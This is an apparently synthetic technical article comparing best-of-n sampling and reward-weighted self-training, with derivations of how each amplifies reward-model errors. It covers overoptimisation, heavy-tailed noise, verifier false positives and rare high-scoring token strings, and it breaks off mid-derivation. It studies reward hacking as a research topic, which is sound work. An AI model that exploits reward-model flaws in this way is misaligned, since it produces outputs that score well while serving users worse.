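# Training on high-reward samples versus choosing the best of n: when each amplifies errors in the reward model

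## The two procedures and the ways a reward model errs

A reward model is a machine-learning model that predicts, as a numerical score, how good people would find an answer to a prompt. Developers use it to improve language models because it can grade far more answers than human raters could. Two simple ways to use its scores are best-of-n sampling and reward-weighted self-training. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers to a prompt and the user receives the one with the highest score. In reward-weighted self-training, the language model writes answers to many prompts, and its developers fine-tune it (train it further) on the high-scoring ones so that it writes more like them.

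When a reward model's scores are wrong, both procedures pass on the errors. If it overrates long answers, best-of-n sampling returns answers that are too long, and a model trained on its own high-reward samples learns to write them. The severity depends on the kind of error and on how strongly the procedure selects for high scores. The *base model* is the language model before any selection or retraining. The *proxy reward* is the score the procedure selects on, and the *true reward* is the quality that score ought to measure.

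### How a reward model learns its scores

Choosing the better of two answers is easier than writing an ideal one, so developers usually collect comparisons. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's judgements of chatbot answers. Someone asked who the South African president was. One model replied "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and suggested checking a recent source. The person preferred the second answer, which was more up to date but also longer and more cautious. The label records only the preference, not which of these differences led to it.

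To turn many such choices into scores, developers take a pretrained language model, replace its output layer with one that produces a single number *r*, and fit it using the Bradley–Terry model. In this model the chance that a person prefers answer *a* to answer *b* depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_a - r_b)}}$$

A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible. Developers usually make only one pass through the comparisons to avoid overfitting, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), which has the same title as the survey.

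Only the differences between scores for the same prompt affect the probabilities, so adding ten to the score of every answer to a prompt changes none of them. Because both answers in a comparison reply to the same prompt, the comparisons don't determine how an answer to one prompt should score relative to an answer to another.

The formula also helps explain why reward models are least reliable on unfamiliar outputs. In the simplest version that Liu and colleagues describe, the score is a weighted sum of features of the text, and training fits the weights to the differences in features between the two answers in each pair. If no pair differs in some feature, for example because no answer repeats a rare word forty times, the comparisons don't constrain that feature's weight. This does no harm on ordinary answers, which lack the feature. It matters when a procedure searches for high scores,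 because the search favors answers that get a large accidental bonus from such a weight.

Reward models match human preferences imperfectly even on comparisons similar to their training data. In *RAFT*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023) used a dataset with 112,000 training comparisons of assistant replies, and their reward model agreed with the human choice on 75.48% of held-out pairs. Some of the remaining quarter probably reflects disagreement among people, which no reward model could predict.

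For mathematics or programming, developers can often replace comparisons with a verifier, which accepts or rejects an output by checking the final answer or running tests. A verifier is in effect a reward model with two possible scores, and it also makes mistakes.

### Best-of-n sampling

Suppose someone asks how long to boil an egg for a soft yolk, and the base model writes the five answers below. The scores are invented, and both columns use the same scale.

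| Answer | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| A. "Six minutes, then cold water." | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| B. Six to seven minutes, with a note on egg size | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| C. A long, confident guide with headings that gives twelve minutes | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| D. "It depends on the egg." | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| E. "Twelve minutes." | −1.0 | −1.0 |

The reward model is right about four of the five. Best-of-n sampling with n = 5 then runs as follows:

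1. Draw five answers from the base model, with enough randomness that they differ.
2. Score each one with the reward model.
3. Return the answer with the highest score and discard the rest.

The user receives C, and the language model stays the same for the next question. Lambert notes that the "Pro" tiers of chat products, which spend extra compute on each query, often use related techniques.

### Reward-weighted self-training

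Self-training begins in the same way and then changes the model:

1. Collect a set of prompts and draw several answers to each from the current model. Lambert gives 10 to 30 or more per prompt as the usual range.
2. Score every answer.
3. Keep the best answers, or give every answer a weight that grows with its score.
4. Fine-tune the model to imitate the kept or weighted answers, with the same objective that developers use for human-written examples.
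5. Go back to step 1 with the new model, and repeat for T rounds.

Most of the variety lies in step 3, where three rules are common.

The first rule keeps every answer that scores above a threshold. With a threshold of 1.5, it keeps B and C and weights them equally. Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2023) applied this rule to machine translation in *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*. They drew one large batch of translations (a "Grow" step) and fine-tuned on it several times ("Improve" steps), raising the threshold each time through values such as 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1. With a verifier, the rule keeps every answer the verifier accepts. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) used this version in *STaR*. They had a model write out its reasoning on arithmetic, school mathematics and common-sense questions, and kept the reasoning that ended in the correct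 answer.

The second rule keeps the top k. In RAFT, Dong and colleagues draw K answers to each prompt and train on the best one, so the model learns to imitate its own best-of-K output. A developer can also take the best answers from the whole pool, but this again requires comparing scores across prompts. Lambert gives an example with five prompts and four answers to each. Choosing the best answer per prompt covers all five prompts, while choosing the top five overall takes two answers to one prompt and none to another. If the reward model tends to score all answers to some prompts higher, choosing the top five overall partly selects prompts instead of answers.

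The third rule keeps every answer and weights it by the exponential of its score, $e^{r/\beta}$, where β is a temperature. A lower β gives the top scores a larger share of the weight. With β = 1, C receives 51% of the total weight and B 31%. With β = 0.5, C receives 70%. This is reward-weighted regression, which Peters and Schaal devised for controlling robots in *Reinforcement Learning by Reward-weighted Regression for Operational Space Control* (2007). *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* (2021) traces the idea to work by Dayan and Hinton in 1997. The form with a temperature appears in *Advantage-Weighted Regression* (2019).

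Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, put nearly all of these methods into one formula. If $p(y)$ is the probability that the current model writes answer $y$ to a prompt, a round of training aims at a new distribution

$$q(y) \propto f(r(y))\, p(y)$$

where $f$ is any function that never falls as the score rises. A step function gives the threshold rule and an exponential gives reward-weighted regression. The differences between methods can be smaller than their names suggest. *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* (2026) cites a proof that training only on successes makes the same update as a version of reward-weighted regression that uses the reward itself as the weight, provided that all rewards are positive and the starting model gives every action some probability.

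Under the exponential rule, a score that is too high by 1 multiplies the answer's weight by $e^{1/\beta}$, whatever the other scores are. Under the top-k rule, the same error matters only if it changes which answers are in the top k. For a related reason, Dong and colleagues conjecture that ranking makes RAFT more robust to noise in the reward. Ranking helps with small errors but not with answer C, which comes first in the ranking.

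Methods also differ in which model they fine-tune in each round. RAFT and ReST continue from the latest model, while STaR and the method of Singh and colleagues restart from the original one. Singh and colleagues found that restarting gave similar results on the target task and much better results on other tasks. However, restarting does not eliminate earlier mistakes, because the training samples still come from the latest model.

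### How PPO differs

Much of the evidence on reward-model errors comes from a different procedure, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which is a standard algorithm for reinforcement learning on language models. PPO also samples answers and scores them. It then compares each score with a baseline, roughly the score to expect on that prompt, and changes the model in proportion to the difference. The five egg answers average 0.9, so PPO would push C up with a strength of 1.6 and B with 1.1, and would push E *down* with 1.9. (In practice a separate model estimates the baseline word by word, and PPO limits how far a single update can go.)

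Self-training does not directly lower the probability of bad samples. In STaR, as Zelikman et al. point out, samples that reach a wrong answer contribute nothing to the update, so they become rarer only because the kept samples become more probable. PPO also draws new samples as the model changes, whereas self-training draws a whole batch from a fixed model and then trains on it. Developers can therefore read the selected samples before the model learns from them, which Gulcehre et al. and Dong et al. both count as a safeguard.

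PPO usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the base model, with distance measured by KL divergence. This is the average, over the new model's outputs, of the natural logarithm of how many times likelier each output is than under the base model. It is expressed in nats, and zero means that the two models behave identically. A model that drops half of its base outputs (by probability) and keeps the rest in proportion has moved by ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. KL divergence does not measure whether the outputs got better. Best-of-n sampling changes no weights, but the answers it returns follow a different distribution from the base model's, so it also has a KL divergence, which is largely determined by n.

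According to Lambert, PPO typically moves much further in KL than best-of-n sampling does, so a failure under PPO need not appear in best-of-n sampling or training on high-reward samples at the strengths people use. Gulcehre and colleagues report in a footnote that PPO quickly learned to exploit two automatic translation metrics, producing output with high scores and poor quality, while ReST also raised the scores on both. They give no numbers and don't say how ReST affected translation quality under those metrics. They also found that ReST beat PPO with a similar amount of training data, 77.8 against 71.6, but those scores are proxy rewards, which exploitation would also raise.

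### Where the costs fall

Best-of-n sampling generates and scores n answers for every question. Self-training does its extra sampling during training and then needs only one answer per question. Gulcehre and colleagues list 16 million distinct samples for one German-to-English benchmark with one Grow step and 32 million with two. Best-of-16 sampling generates 15 extra answers per question, so it would reach 16 million extra samples after about 1.07 million questions, ignoring the compute used for fine-tuning. A busy chatbot would get that many questions quickly, but a research project may never get that many. The two procedures can also be combined. With fewer than 10 samples per sentence, the best ReST model matched the reward model score that the starting model, which had only had ordinary supervised training, reached with 200.

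PPO needs more memory than either, since it typically holds four models at once, while RAFT can load one at a time.

Whether the computation happens during training or while answering also affects how long errors last. If developers using best-of-n sampling discover that their reward model overrates long answers, they can replace it, and the next answer will be free of the fault. A self-trained model has the fault in its weights, so they must go back to an earlier version and train again. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of self-improving systems, makes the same distinction between mistakes made while answering, which disappear with the answer, and bad weight updates, which stay until someone rolls them back.

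### Kinds of error

A *random error* is an error that no feature of the output predicts. The reward model still gives the same text the same score each time, but two similar answers may receive errors in opposite directions. Random error affects best-of-n sampling because the winning answer tends to be one whose error raised its score. Retraining on such winners is less of a problem, since their errors share no feature that the model could learn. Very short outputs are an exception. If the whole output is a single number, the model can learn to repeat a number that the reward model scored too high.

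A *systematic error* is tied to a recurring feature that a model can learn to produce. Lambert lists symptoms common in early chat models: stock openings such as "Certainly!", repetition and hedging, flattery, and too much apologising. He says it is still an open question which training faults cause which symptoms. The error on Answer C is systematic if the reward model gives credit for headings and a confident tone.

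When the reward comes from a verifier, a *false positive* is a wrong output that the verifier accepts, and a *false negative* is a correct output that it rejects, such as "0.5" where the answer key has "1/2". False negatives waste samples, and if the verifier always rejects the same style of answer, the model also learns to avoid that style. False positives are worse for self-training, because the model learns to imitate them.

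How common these errors are depends on both the verifier and the difficulty of the questions. In one of the STaR datasets, each question has five options, and the verifier checks only the option chosen. If a model reasons soundly on half of its attempts and guesses on the rest, one guess in five is lucky, so the verifier accepts 60% of attempts, and 83% of those contain sound reasoning. The share of accepted outputs that are right is called *precision*. On harder questions, where the model reasons soundly only one time in ten, the same verifier accepts 28% of attempts and its precision drops to 36%. STaR can make this worse because, on questions the model got wrong, it shows the model the correct answer and prompts it for reasoning that leads there. Singh and colleagues tried this in preliminary experiments and found a substantial increase in solutions with a correct answer and incorrect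 reasoning.

Some errors appear only on *rare outputs*. Lambert gives the example of repeated unusual tokens (the word fragments that language models write in) that happen to raise the score. If the base model produces such an output once in 10,000 samples and it always scores highest, best-of-16 sampling would return it for about one question in 600, and best-of-1,000 for nearly one in 10. Self-training draws far more samples in total than best-of-n draws for a single question. A pool of 225,000 samples (7,500 prompts with 30 answers each) would contain about 22 of these outputs, and a rule that keeps the highest scores overall would keep all of them.

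Different sources of reward tend to have different errors. Chen and colleagues rank them from proof checkers, which accept no false proofs, through software tests and learned reward models, down to a model's own confidence in its answer. They observe that self-improvement has worked better with sources higher in the ranking, though they describe this as a qualitative pattern, not a measured law. Confidence ranks last partly because its errors are systematic, so a loop that rewards it reinforces the model's most confident mistakes.

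### Three meanings of "amplify"

People who say that a procedure amplifies reward-model errors can mean quite different things:

1. *Shortfall*: the true reward rises by less than the proxy reward does.
2. *Enrichment*: outputs that the reward model wrongly rewards become more common than they were in the base model.
3. *Net harm*: the true reward ends up below the base model's.

The egg example shows how they differ. We assume that the base model gives each of the five answers a fifth of the time, and that one round of fine-tuning reproduces the weighted samples exactly.

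| Procedure | Proxy reward | True reward | Share of answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.90 | 0.30 | 20% |
| Best of 2 | 1.62 | 0.54 | 36% |
| Best of 5, or one round of training on the best of 5 | 2.25 | 0.23 | 67% |
| Training on scores above 0.5 | 1.83 | 0.83 | 33% |
| Training on scores above 1.5 | 2.25 | 0.75 | 50% |
| Exponential weights, β = 1 | 2.01 | 0.47 | 51% |
| Exponential weights, β = 0.5 | 2.30 | 0.20 | 70% |

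The reward model and its one mistake are the same in every row. Every procedure shows shortfall and enrichment, but only two rows show net harm. In both, a weaker setting of the same procedure would have left users better off than the base model.

With a verifier, enrichment of false positives is almost unavoidable, because training on accepted outputs makes all of them more common by the same factor. In the five-option example with 60% acceptance, lucky guesses rise from 10% of the model's output to 17%, but sound reasoning rises from 50% to 83%, so the model is much better overall. Training would make the model worse overall only if the verifier accepted wrong outputs at a higher rate than right ones.

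*Overoptimisation* is the stage at which proxy reward still rises while true reward falls, and experiments have since measured it. It is a case of Goodhart's law, Charles Goodhart's observation that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control, popularly restated as a measure ceasing to be a good measure when it becomes a target. Lambert distinguishes overoptimisation from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. Testing on new prompts exposes overfitting but not overoptimisation if the same reward model does the grading, because it still gives a high score to the long, confident guide that says to boil a soft-boiled egg for twelve minutes.

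## Mathematical analysis of choosing the best of n samples

Best-of-n sampling is simple enough that we can write down exactly how it changes a model's outputs. The procedure depends only on the order of the scores, so we can replace each output's score with its *rank* F, the share of the base model's outputs to the same prompt that score no higher. An output with F = 0.9 scores at least as high as 90% of the base model's outputs to that prompt.

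### The distribution of the chosen output

Assume for now that no two outputs have the same score. The winner of n independent samples has a rank of at most F only if all n samples do, which has probability $F^n$. The rate at which $F^n$ grows with F is $nF^{n-1}$, so if the base model writes output y with probability p(y), best-of-n sampling returns it with probability

$$p_n(y) = n\,F(y)^{n-1}\,p(y)$$

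With n = 16, the highest-scoring outputs become 16 times more likely, and an output with the median score becomes about 2,000 times less likely. Outputs that score in the top 17% become more likely, and the rest become less likely.

The formula assumes that each output is very improbable. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the general version, $F^n - F_-^n$, where $F_-$ is the probability that a sample scores strictly lower than the output in question. For answer C in the egg example, $F = 1$ and $F_- = 0.8$, so best-of-5 returns it with probability $1 - 0.8^5$, the 67% given earlier.

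Best-of-n sampling can make an output at most n times as likely, however wrong the reward model is. It can only return an output it has drawn, and the chance of drawing a given output at least once in n tries is at most n times its probability in a single draw. Exponential weighting has no such limit, because at a low enough temperature a single overrated output can receive nearly all the weight.

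To get from ranks to quality, let t(F) be the average true reward of the outputs at rank F. The average true reward of best-of-n sampling is then

$$R_n = \int_0^1 t(F)\; n F^{n-1}\, dF$$

As n grows, the weight $nF^{n-1}$ becomes concentrated near F = 1. The selected sample's average rank is n/(n+1), so the best of 16 samples has a higher proxy reward than a new sample from the base model 94% of the time. Whether users benefit depends on the shape of t, especially near F = 1.

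### The KL divergence

The KL divergence from the base model is the average of $\ln(nF^{n-1})$ over the returned outputs. The winner's ln F averages −1/n, so

$$\text{KL} = \ln n + (n-1)\left(-\tfrac{1}{n}\right) = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

This comes to 1.84 nats for n = 16 and 5.91 nats for n = 1,000. The formula doesn't depend on the reward model, so one that assigned meaningless scores would move the outputs exactly as far as a perfect one.

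Beirami and colleagues proved that this formula is only an upper bound on the divergence, although many papers used it as the exact value. It is nearly exact when the n samples are unlikely to include the same output twice. If no output has a probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most 2n(n−1)δ. This error is negligible for answers of a paragraph or more. With δ at one in a million and n = 16, for example, it is below 0.0005 nats.

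The formula's error can be large for short answers. Their counterexample is a model that writes 0 or 1 with equal probability. The true divergence levels off once best-of-n sampling returns the preferred digit nearly every time. It never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula's value keeps growing with n. For the five egg answers, the formula gives 0.81 at n = 5, close to the true value of 0.77, but at n = 100 it gives 3.62 when the true value is 1.61. A graph that uses the formula for multiple-choice questions therefore overstates how far the outputs have moved.

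### Independent normal noise

The simplest way to represent a flawed reward model is to add noise to the true reward. Suppose that true reward is normally distributed across the base model's outputs, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that the proxy reward equals the true reward plus independent normal noise with the same standard deviation. Given two random outputs, this reward model gives the truly better one a higher score 75% of the time, which is about how often the RAFT reward model matched people's choices.

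A high proxy reward then comes partly from quality and partly from luck. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the split. With both means at zero, the expected true reward of an output with proxy reward u is

$$E[\text{true} \mid \text{proxy} = u] = u \cdot \frac{\text{variance of true reward}}{\text{variance of true reward} + \text{variance of noise}}$$

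When the true reward and the reward model's error have equal variances, half of the winner's average proxy reward is true reward. The proxy reward then has a standard deviation of √2. The largest of 16 standard normal draws averages 1.77, so at n = 16 the winner's proxy reward averages 1.77 × √2 = 2.50 and its true reward averages 1.25. The table gives all gains in standard deviations of true reward.

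| n | KL (nats) | Proxy gain | True gain | True gain with a perfect reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.77 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

Half of the apparent gain is real at every n, and the other half is shortfall in the sense of the previous section. The true gain never falls as n grows, and it stays at 71% of what a perfect reward model would give. More noise would make both fractions smaller, but the true gain still wouldn't fall. Someone who knew that their reward model's errors were like this could raise n as far as their budget allowed.

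Gao and colleagues found that the true reward eventually fell in their experiments, and concluded by the same reasoning that independent normal noise could not be the whole explanation. They attributed the fall mostly to how reward models behave on outputs unlike their training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, a reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

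### Heavy-tailed noise

Even independent noise can cancel the benefit of selection if extreme errors are common enough. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) compares two kinds of noise. With *light-tailed* noise, such as normal noise, the probability of a large error falls very quickly as its size grows. With *heavy-tailed* noise, that probability falls more slowly than any exponential curve.

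The earlier post *When is Goodhart catastrophic* (Thomas and Kwa, 2023) explains why this matters by considering how an output could reach a very high total of quality plus error. If both are normally distributed, the log-probability of a value x falls as x²/2. A total of 10 then lowers the log-probability by 50 if it all comes from error, but by only 25 if quality and error supply 5 each. The most likely way to reach a high total is therefore a mix of the two, so high-scoring outputs are also good. If the log-probability instead falls as the square root of x for both, a total of 100 lowers it by 10 if it comes from one source and by about 14 if the two share it equally. High-scoring outputs are then extreme in one respect and ordinary in the other. If errors have the heavier tail, the extreme part is almost always the error.

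Kwa and colleagues analyzed a procedure that keeps every output with a proxy reward above a threshold. They proved that as the threshold rises, the average true reward of the kept outputs returns to the base model's average if the noise is independent of true reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail than true reward does. If the noise has a tail lighter than any exponential and true reward has no upper limit, the average true reward instead grows without bound.

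Both results also hold for best-of-n sampling. Given the second-highest score among the n samples, the best sample is a random base-model output that scores above it. Best-of-n sampling is therefore a threshold rule whose threshold is the second-highest score, which rises with n.

A rough example shows how the true reward of the chosen sample rises and then falls as n grows. Suppose that true reward follows a standard normal distribution and that the reward model overrates one output in 200 by more than 10. Four samples are unlikely to include such an output, so selection mostly finds better answers. A set of 1,000 samples includes about five. The highest true reward in that set is only about 3.2, so one of the five is almost certainly chosen, and its true reward is close to that of a random sample.

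Kwa and colleagues recommend bounded rewards for reinforcement learning. However, bounding the scores with an order-preserving function, such as an S-shaped one, would not help best-of-n sampling, which uses only the order of the scores. Capping the scores does help if ties are then broken at random, because the threshold can no longer rise past the cap.

The evidence on real reward models is mildly reassuring. Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 Llama 7B-chat outputs with the reward model Starling 7B-alpha, and the scores looked roughly normal. This suggests light-tailed errors but doesn't prove it, and 16,000 samples provide little information about errors rarer than one in several thousand. They therefore searched directly for high-scoring token sequences. The best one scored 2.24, while the chat model's outputs averaged 0.33. Its log-probability was about −1,340, too low for it to be sampled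 at any feasible n.

Commenters on the post objected more to the independence assumption. One of them argued that a proxy usually fails because it behaves differently on unfamiliar inputs. A human judge may assess ordinary research proposals well but be unable to assess one full of expert manipulation, and that error does not resemble random noise. Thomas and Kwa agreed that the assumption is strong, but they wanted to show that selection can fail even when errors are unrelated to quality. Under independence, the worst outcome is that quality returns to the base level. Selection can do net harm only if the outputs that the reward model overrates most are also worse than average, as answer C is.

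### Accept/reject verifiers

A verifier gives many outputs the same score, so best-of-n sampling needs a rule for ties. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) derives the success rate when the rule is to return a random accepted sample and returning nothing counts as a failure.

Say that 30% of the base model's answers to a question are right, and that the verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. A single sample is right and accepted with probability a = 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27. It is wrong and accepted with probability 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. The chance that the verifier accepts it is therefore s = 0.41. At least one of n samples passes with probability $1-(1-s)^n$, and a random accepted sample is right with probability a/s, which is the verifier's precision. The chance of returning a right answer is the product:

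$$S_n = \frac{a}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^n\right)$$

| n | Chance that some sample is right (coverage) | Chance of returning a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 27.0% |
| 2 | 51.0% | 42.9% |
| 4 | 76.0% | 57.9% |
| 8 | 94.2% | 64.9% |
| 16 | 99.7% | 65.8% |
| No limit | 100% | 65.9% |

The success rate never falls as n grows, but it levels off at the precision, 65.9%, because more samples make it more likely that at least one answer passes without changing the share of passing answers that are correct. Nearly all of the benefit is reached by n = 8.

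How high the ceiling is depends on the gap between the two acceptance rates. Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, analyse a procedure that keeps sampling until the verifier accepts something, which has the same ceiling. If p is the share of right answers, τ the acceptance rate for right answers and f the rate for wrong ones, their result amounts to

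$$\text{ceiling} - p = \frac{p(1-p)(\tau - f)}{s}$$

In this example, the gain over the base model is 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.7 / 0.41, or about 36 percentage points. The gain is positive whenever τ exceeds f, the same condition as for training on accepted outputs.

A ceiling calculated from average accuracy can be far too high. Suppose the 30% averages two equal groups of questions, one that the model gets right 60% of the time and one that it never gets right. The ceiling is 87% for the first group and 0% for the second, which averages 44%, not 66%. Differences in difficulty this large are realistic. Iyengar notes that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves the average problem in the MATH benchmark 27% of the time. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would give 96% coverage, but the measured solve rates give 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

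Asking the verifier several times and taking a majority vote removes random error in the verdicts but reinforces systematic error, so it may or may not raise the ceiling. Suppose the verifier is a language model whose verdicts vary from call to call. If each call errs independently at the rates above, a majority of three accepts 97.2% of right answers and 10.4% of wrong ones, and the ceiling rises to 80%. Now suppose a quarter of the wrong answers are persuasive enough to pass on 80% of calls, while the rest never pass. A single call still accepts 20% of wrong answers, but a majority of three accepts 22.4%, and the ceiling falls slightly, to 65.0%. With unlimited calls it would be 63.2%. Iyengar's general condition is that voting lowers the ceiling when it multiplies false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones.

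### A rare output that scores highest

The previous section described rare strings of odd tokens that always score highest. To see how they affect quality, suppose that they make up 0.1% of the base model's samples and that the reward model scores all other outputs perfectly. Best-of-n sampling then returns one of these strings with probability $1-0.999^n$. Let their true reward be −5 and that of all other outputs be standard normal.

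| n | Chance of returning the bad output | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.0 |
| 16 | 1.6% | 1.66 |
| 50 | 4.9% | 1.90 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.79 |
| 1,000 | 63% | −1.97 |

The reward model's flaw barely matters at n = 16. True reward peaks near n = 50, and by n = 1,000 choosing the best of n gives much worse results than the base model. Ordinary accuracy tests would barely reveal the flaw, because the reward model ranks only about 0.2% of random pairs incorrectly. Under repeated retraining, the frequency of the same output changes differently, because each round starts with the outputs that the previous round made more common.

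If the developer turned the same scores into an accept/reject rule that passes the top 41% of outputs, bad outputs would make up 0.1/41 of the accepted ones. The procedure would return a bad output about 0.24% of the time, whether n were 16 or 16 million, because it chooses from the same pool at every n. A rule that takes the top score chooses from a smaller and more extreme part of the pool as n grows. Iyengar proves that the success rate of the top-score rule tends towards the precision at the very top of the score range, which is zero in this example.

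If the highest-scoring answers are the most reliable, though, taking the top one is better than choosing at random among accepted answers, because it uses differences in score that a pass mark ignores.

### When true reward starts to fall

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, call the n beyond which true reward declines the *hacking threshold*. They locate it by setting the derivative of $R_n$ with respect to n to zero:

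$$\int_0^1 t(F)\,(1 + n\ln F)\,F^{n-1}\,dF = 0$$

The factor 1 + n ln F is negative for ranks below $e^{-1/n}$ and positive above, so raising n slightly moves probability from the lower ranks to the higher ones. At n = 16 the dividing line is at 0.94, and a further sample helps if the top 6% of outputs by proxy reward are truly better than those just below them. Ranks near the line count more in this comparison than ranks far down. At n = 100 the comparison is between roughly the top 1% and the outputs just below them.

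As an example, let t(F) = F − 0.5F²⁰. True reward climbs with proxy rank until about the 89th percentile and then drops to 0.5 at the very top. Integrating gives

$$R_n = \frac{n}{n+1} - \frac{0.5\,n}{n+20}$$

This rises from 0.48 at n = 1 to a peak of 0.75 at n = 8, then falls towards 0.5. Drawing more than eight samples therefore gives worse answers than drawing eight, even though the reward model is informative over most of its range.

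Khalaf and colleagues usefully show that if true reward declines with proxy rank at the very top, best-of-n sampling must eventually get worse as n grows. $R_n$ has at most one turning point when t has only one, but their claim that this holds for any bounded true reward is too strong. If we add 0.5F²⁰⁰⁰ to the example, so that the most extreme outputs are good again, $R_n$ peaks at n = 8, falls to 0.59 near n = 185, and then climbs past 0.9 by n = 10,000.

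Their test for whether true reward rises at first also fails in some cases, because it uses the slope of t at the lowest ranks, which best-of-n sampling mostly avoids. With t(F) = 1 + F − 2F², the slope there is positive, so the test predicts an initial improvement, but true reward falls from 0.83 at n = 1 to 0.67 at n = 2 and keeps falling. A developer should therefore estimate t across its whole range, which requires true-reward labels for a sample of outputs, including enough from the top ranks to estimate t there.

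### What plain best-of-n sampling can guarantee

Developers rarely know t in such detail. They may know only that the reward model is accurate on average, and theorists disagree about how well best-of-n sampling performs under that assumption.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, assume that the reward model's squared error, averaged over the base model's outputs, is at most ε². They compare best-of-n sampling with some better model that one would like to match. The comparison is only fair if the base model sometimes writes what the better model writes, so they measure how many times likelier the better model makes its own outputs, on average, than the base model does. Call this number C. Leaving out constants, logarithms and the range of the reward, they show that best-of-n sampling falls short of the better model's true reward by at most about

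$$\frac{C}{n} + \sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon$$

The term C/n accounts for the risk of not drawing a good enough output, and it shrinks as n grows. The term √n ε, which increases with n, accounts for the risk of choosing an output that the reward model overrates. It contains a square root because choosing the best of n samples makes any output at most n times likelier, and errors weighted by a factor of at most n have an average size of at most √n ε.

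The best compromise is an n of about $(C/\varepsilon)^{2/3}$, which leaves a shortfall that scales as $\varepsilon^{2/3}$. Huang and colleagues prove that in the worst case no choice of n does better, whereas a more elaborate procedure can achieve a shortfall proportional to ε. For ε = 0.001, the shortfalls are roughly 0.01 and 0.001. Plain best-of-n sampling can adjust only n, and raising n to find better outputs also exposes the procedure to more errors in the reward model.

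They also show that plain best-of-n sampling, with a suitable n, matches the best possible rate when each output's probability under the better model is at most a fixed multiple of its probability under the base model. Tasks with right and wrong answers can meet this condition. If 30% of the base model's answers are right, a model that keeps only those makes each of them about 3.3 times as likely. In open-ended writing, a much better model may make some outputs enormously more likely than the base model does, and the condition then fails.

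Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, dispute the setup but not the proofs. (Adam Block co-wrote both papers.) Multiplying every score by ten changes the squared error but not which output best-of-n sampling chooses. And because reward models learn from comparisons, the exact size of a "true reward" may have no meaning. Sriraman and Block therefore measure the reward model by its *pairwise error*, the chance that it ranks two random outputs from the base model in the wrong order, with ties counting half. They measure success by *win rate*, the chance that the returned output is truly better than an output from the base model.

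In these terms, the shortfall in win rate against the better model is at most about n times the pairwise error, plus the part of the better model's probability that exceeds n times the base model's. They prove that no procedure limited to sampling and scoring can improve on this bound by more than a logarithmic factor in the worst case, so well-tuned best-of-n sampling is close to optimal for win rate. They agree with Huang and colleagues that best-of-n can still fail at large n, and both papers propose variants that avoid this.

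The disagreement is about whether it matters how bad a bad output is. In the rare-output example, best-of-16 has a true win rate of 93% against the base model. If the bad output's true reward were −100 instead of −5, the win rate would still be 93%, but the average true reward would drop from 1.66 to 0.15. Sriraman and Block acknowledge that a small pairwise error cannot guarantee a high average reward. Win rate seems the better measure for a writing assistant, where the user can simply retry after a poor draft. Average reward is better where one terrible output can outweigh many good ones, as with medical advice or commands an agent will execute.

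Neither guarantee is very informative for reward models as inaccurate as those now used for open-ended tasks. With a pairwise error of 25%, the bound of Sriraman and Block already allows a total loss at n = 4. But with the same pairwise error and independent normal noise, true reward keeps rising as n grows. In the rare-output example, the reward model misjudges only 0.2% of pairs, yet choosing the best of 1,000 samples does serious damage. A developer therefore cannot determine how large an n is safe from a single accuracy figure, and needs to know how accurate the reward model is among the outputs it scores highest.

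## Mathematical analysis of retraining on high-reward samples

Under ideal conditions, a model trained for one round on best-of-n samples produces the same outputs as best-of-n sampling from the original model, so errors in the reward model affect both methods in the same way. The methods differ when developers repeat the training or when training falls short of the ideal.

### How rounds add up

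Fine-tuning makes the training samples as probable as possible. With unlimited samples and a model that can represent any distribution, the best fit is the distribution that the samples came from. A single answer from a model trained on best-of-n winners therefore has the same distribution as the winner of a best-of-n draw. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) expresses this in terms of KL divergence. Fine-tuning on the winners minimises the divergence between the best-of-n distribution and the model, which is zero only when the two match.

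The second round starts from this new model. An output with rank F among the base model's outputs has rank $F^n$ among the new model's, because that is the share of winners that score no higher. Choosing the best of n again gives

$$(F^n)^n = F^{n^2}$$

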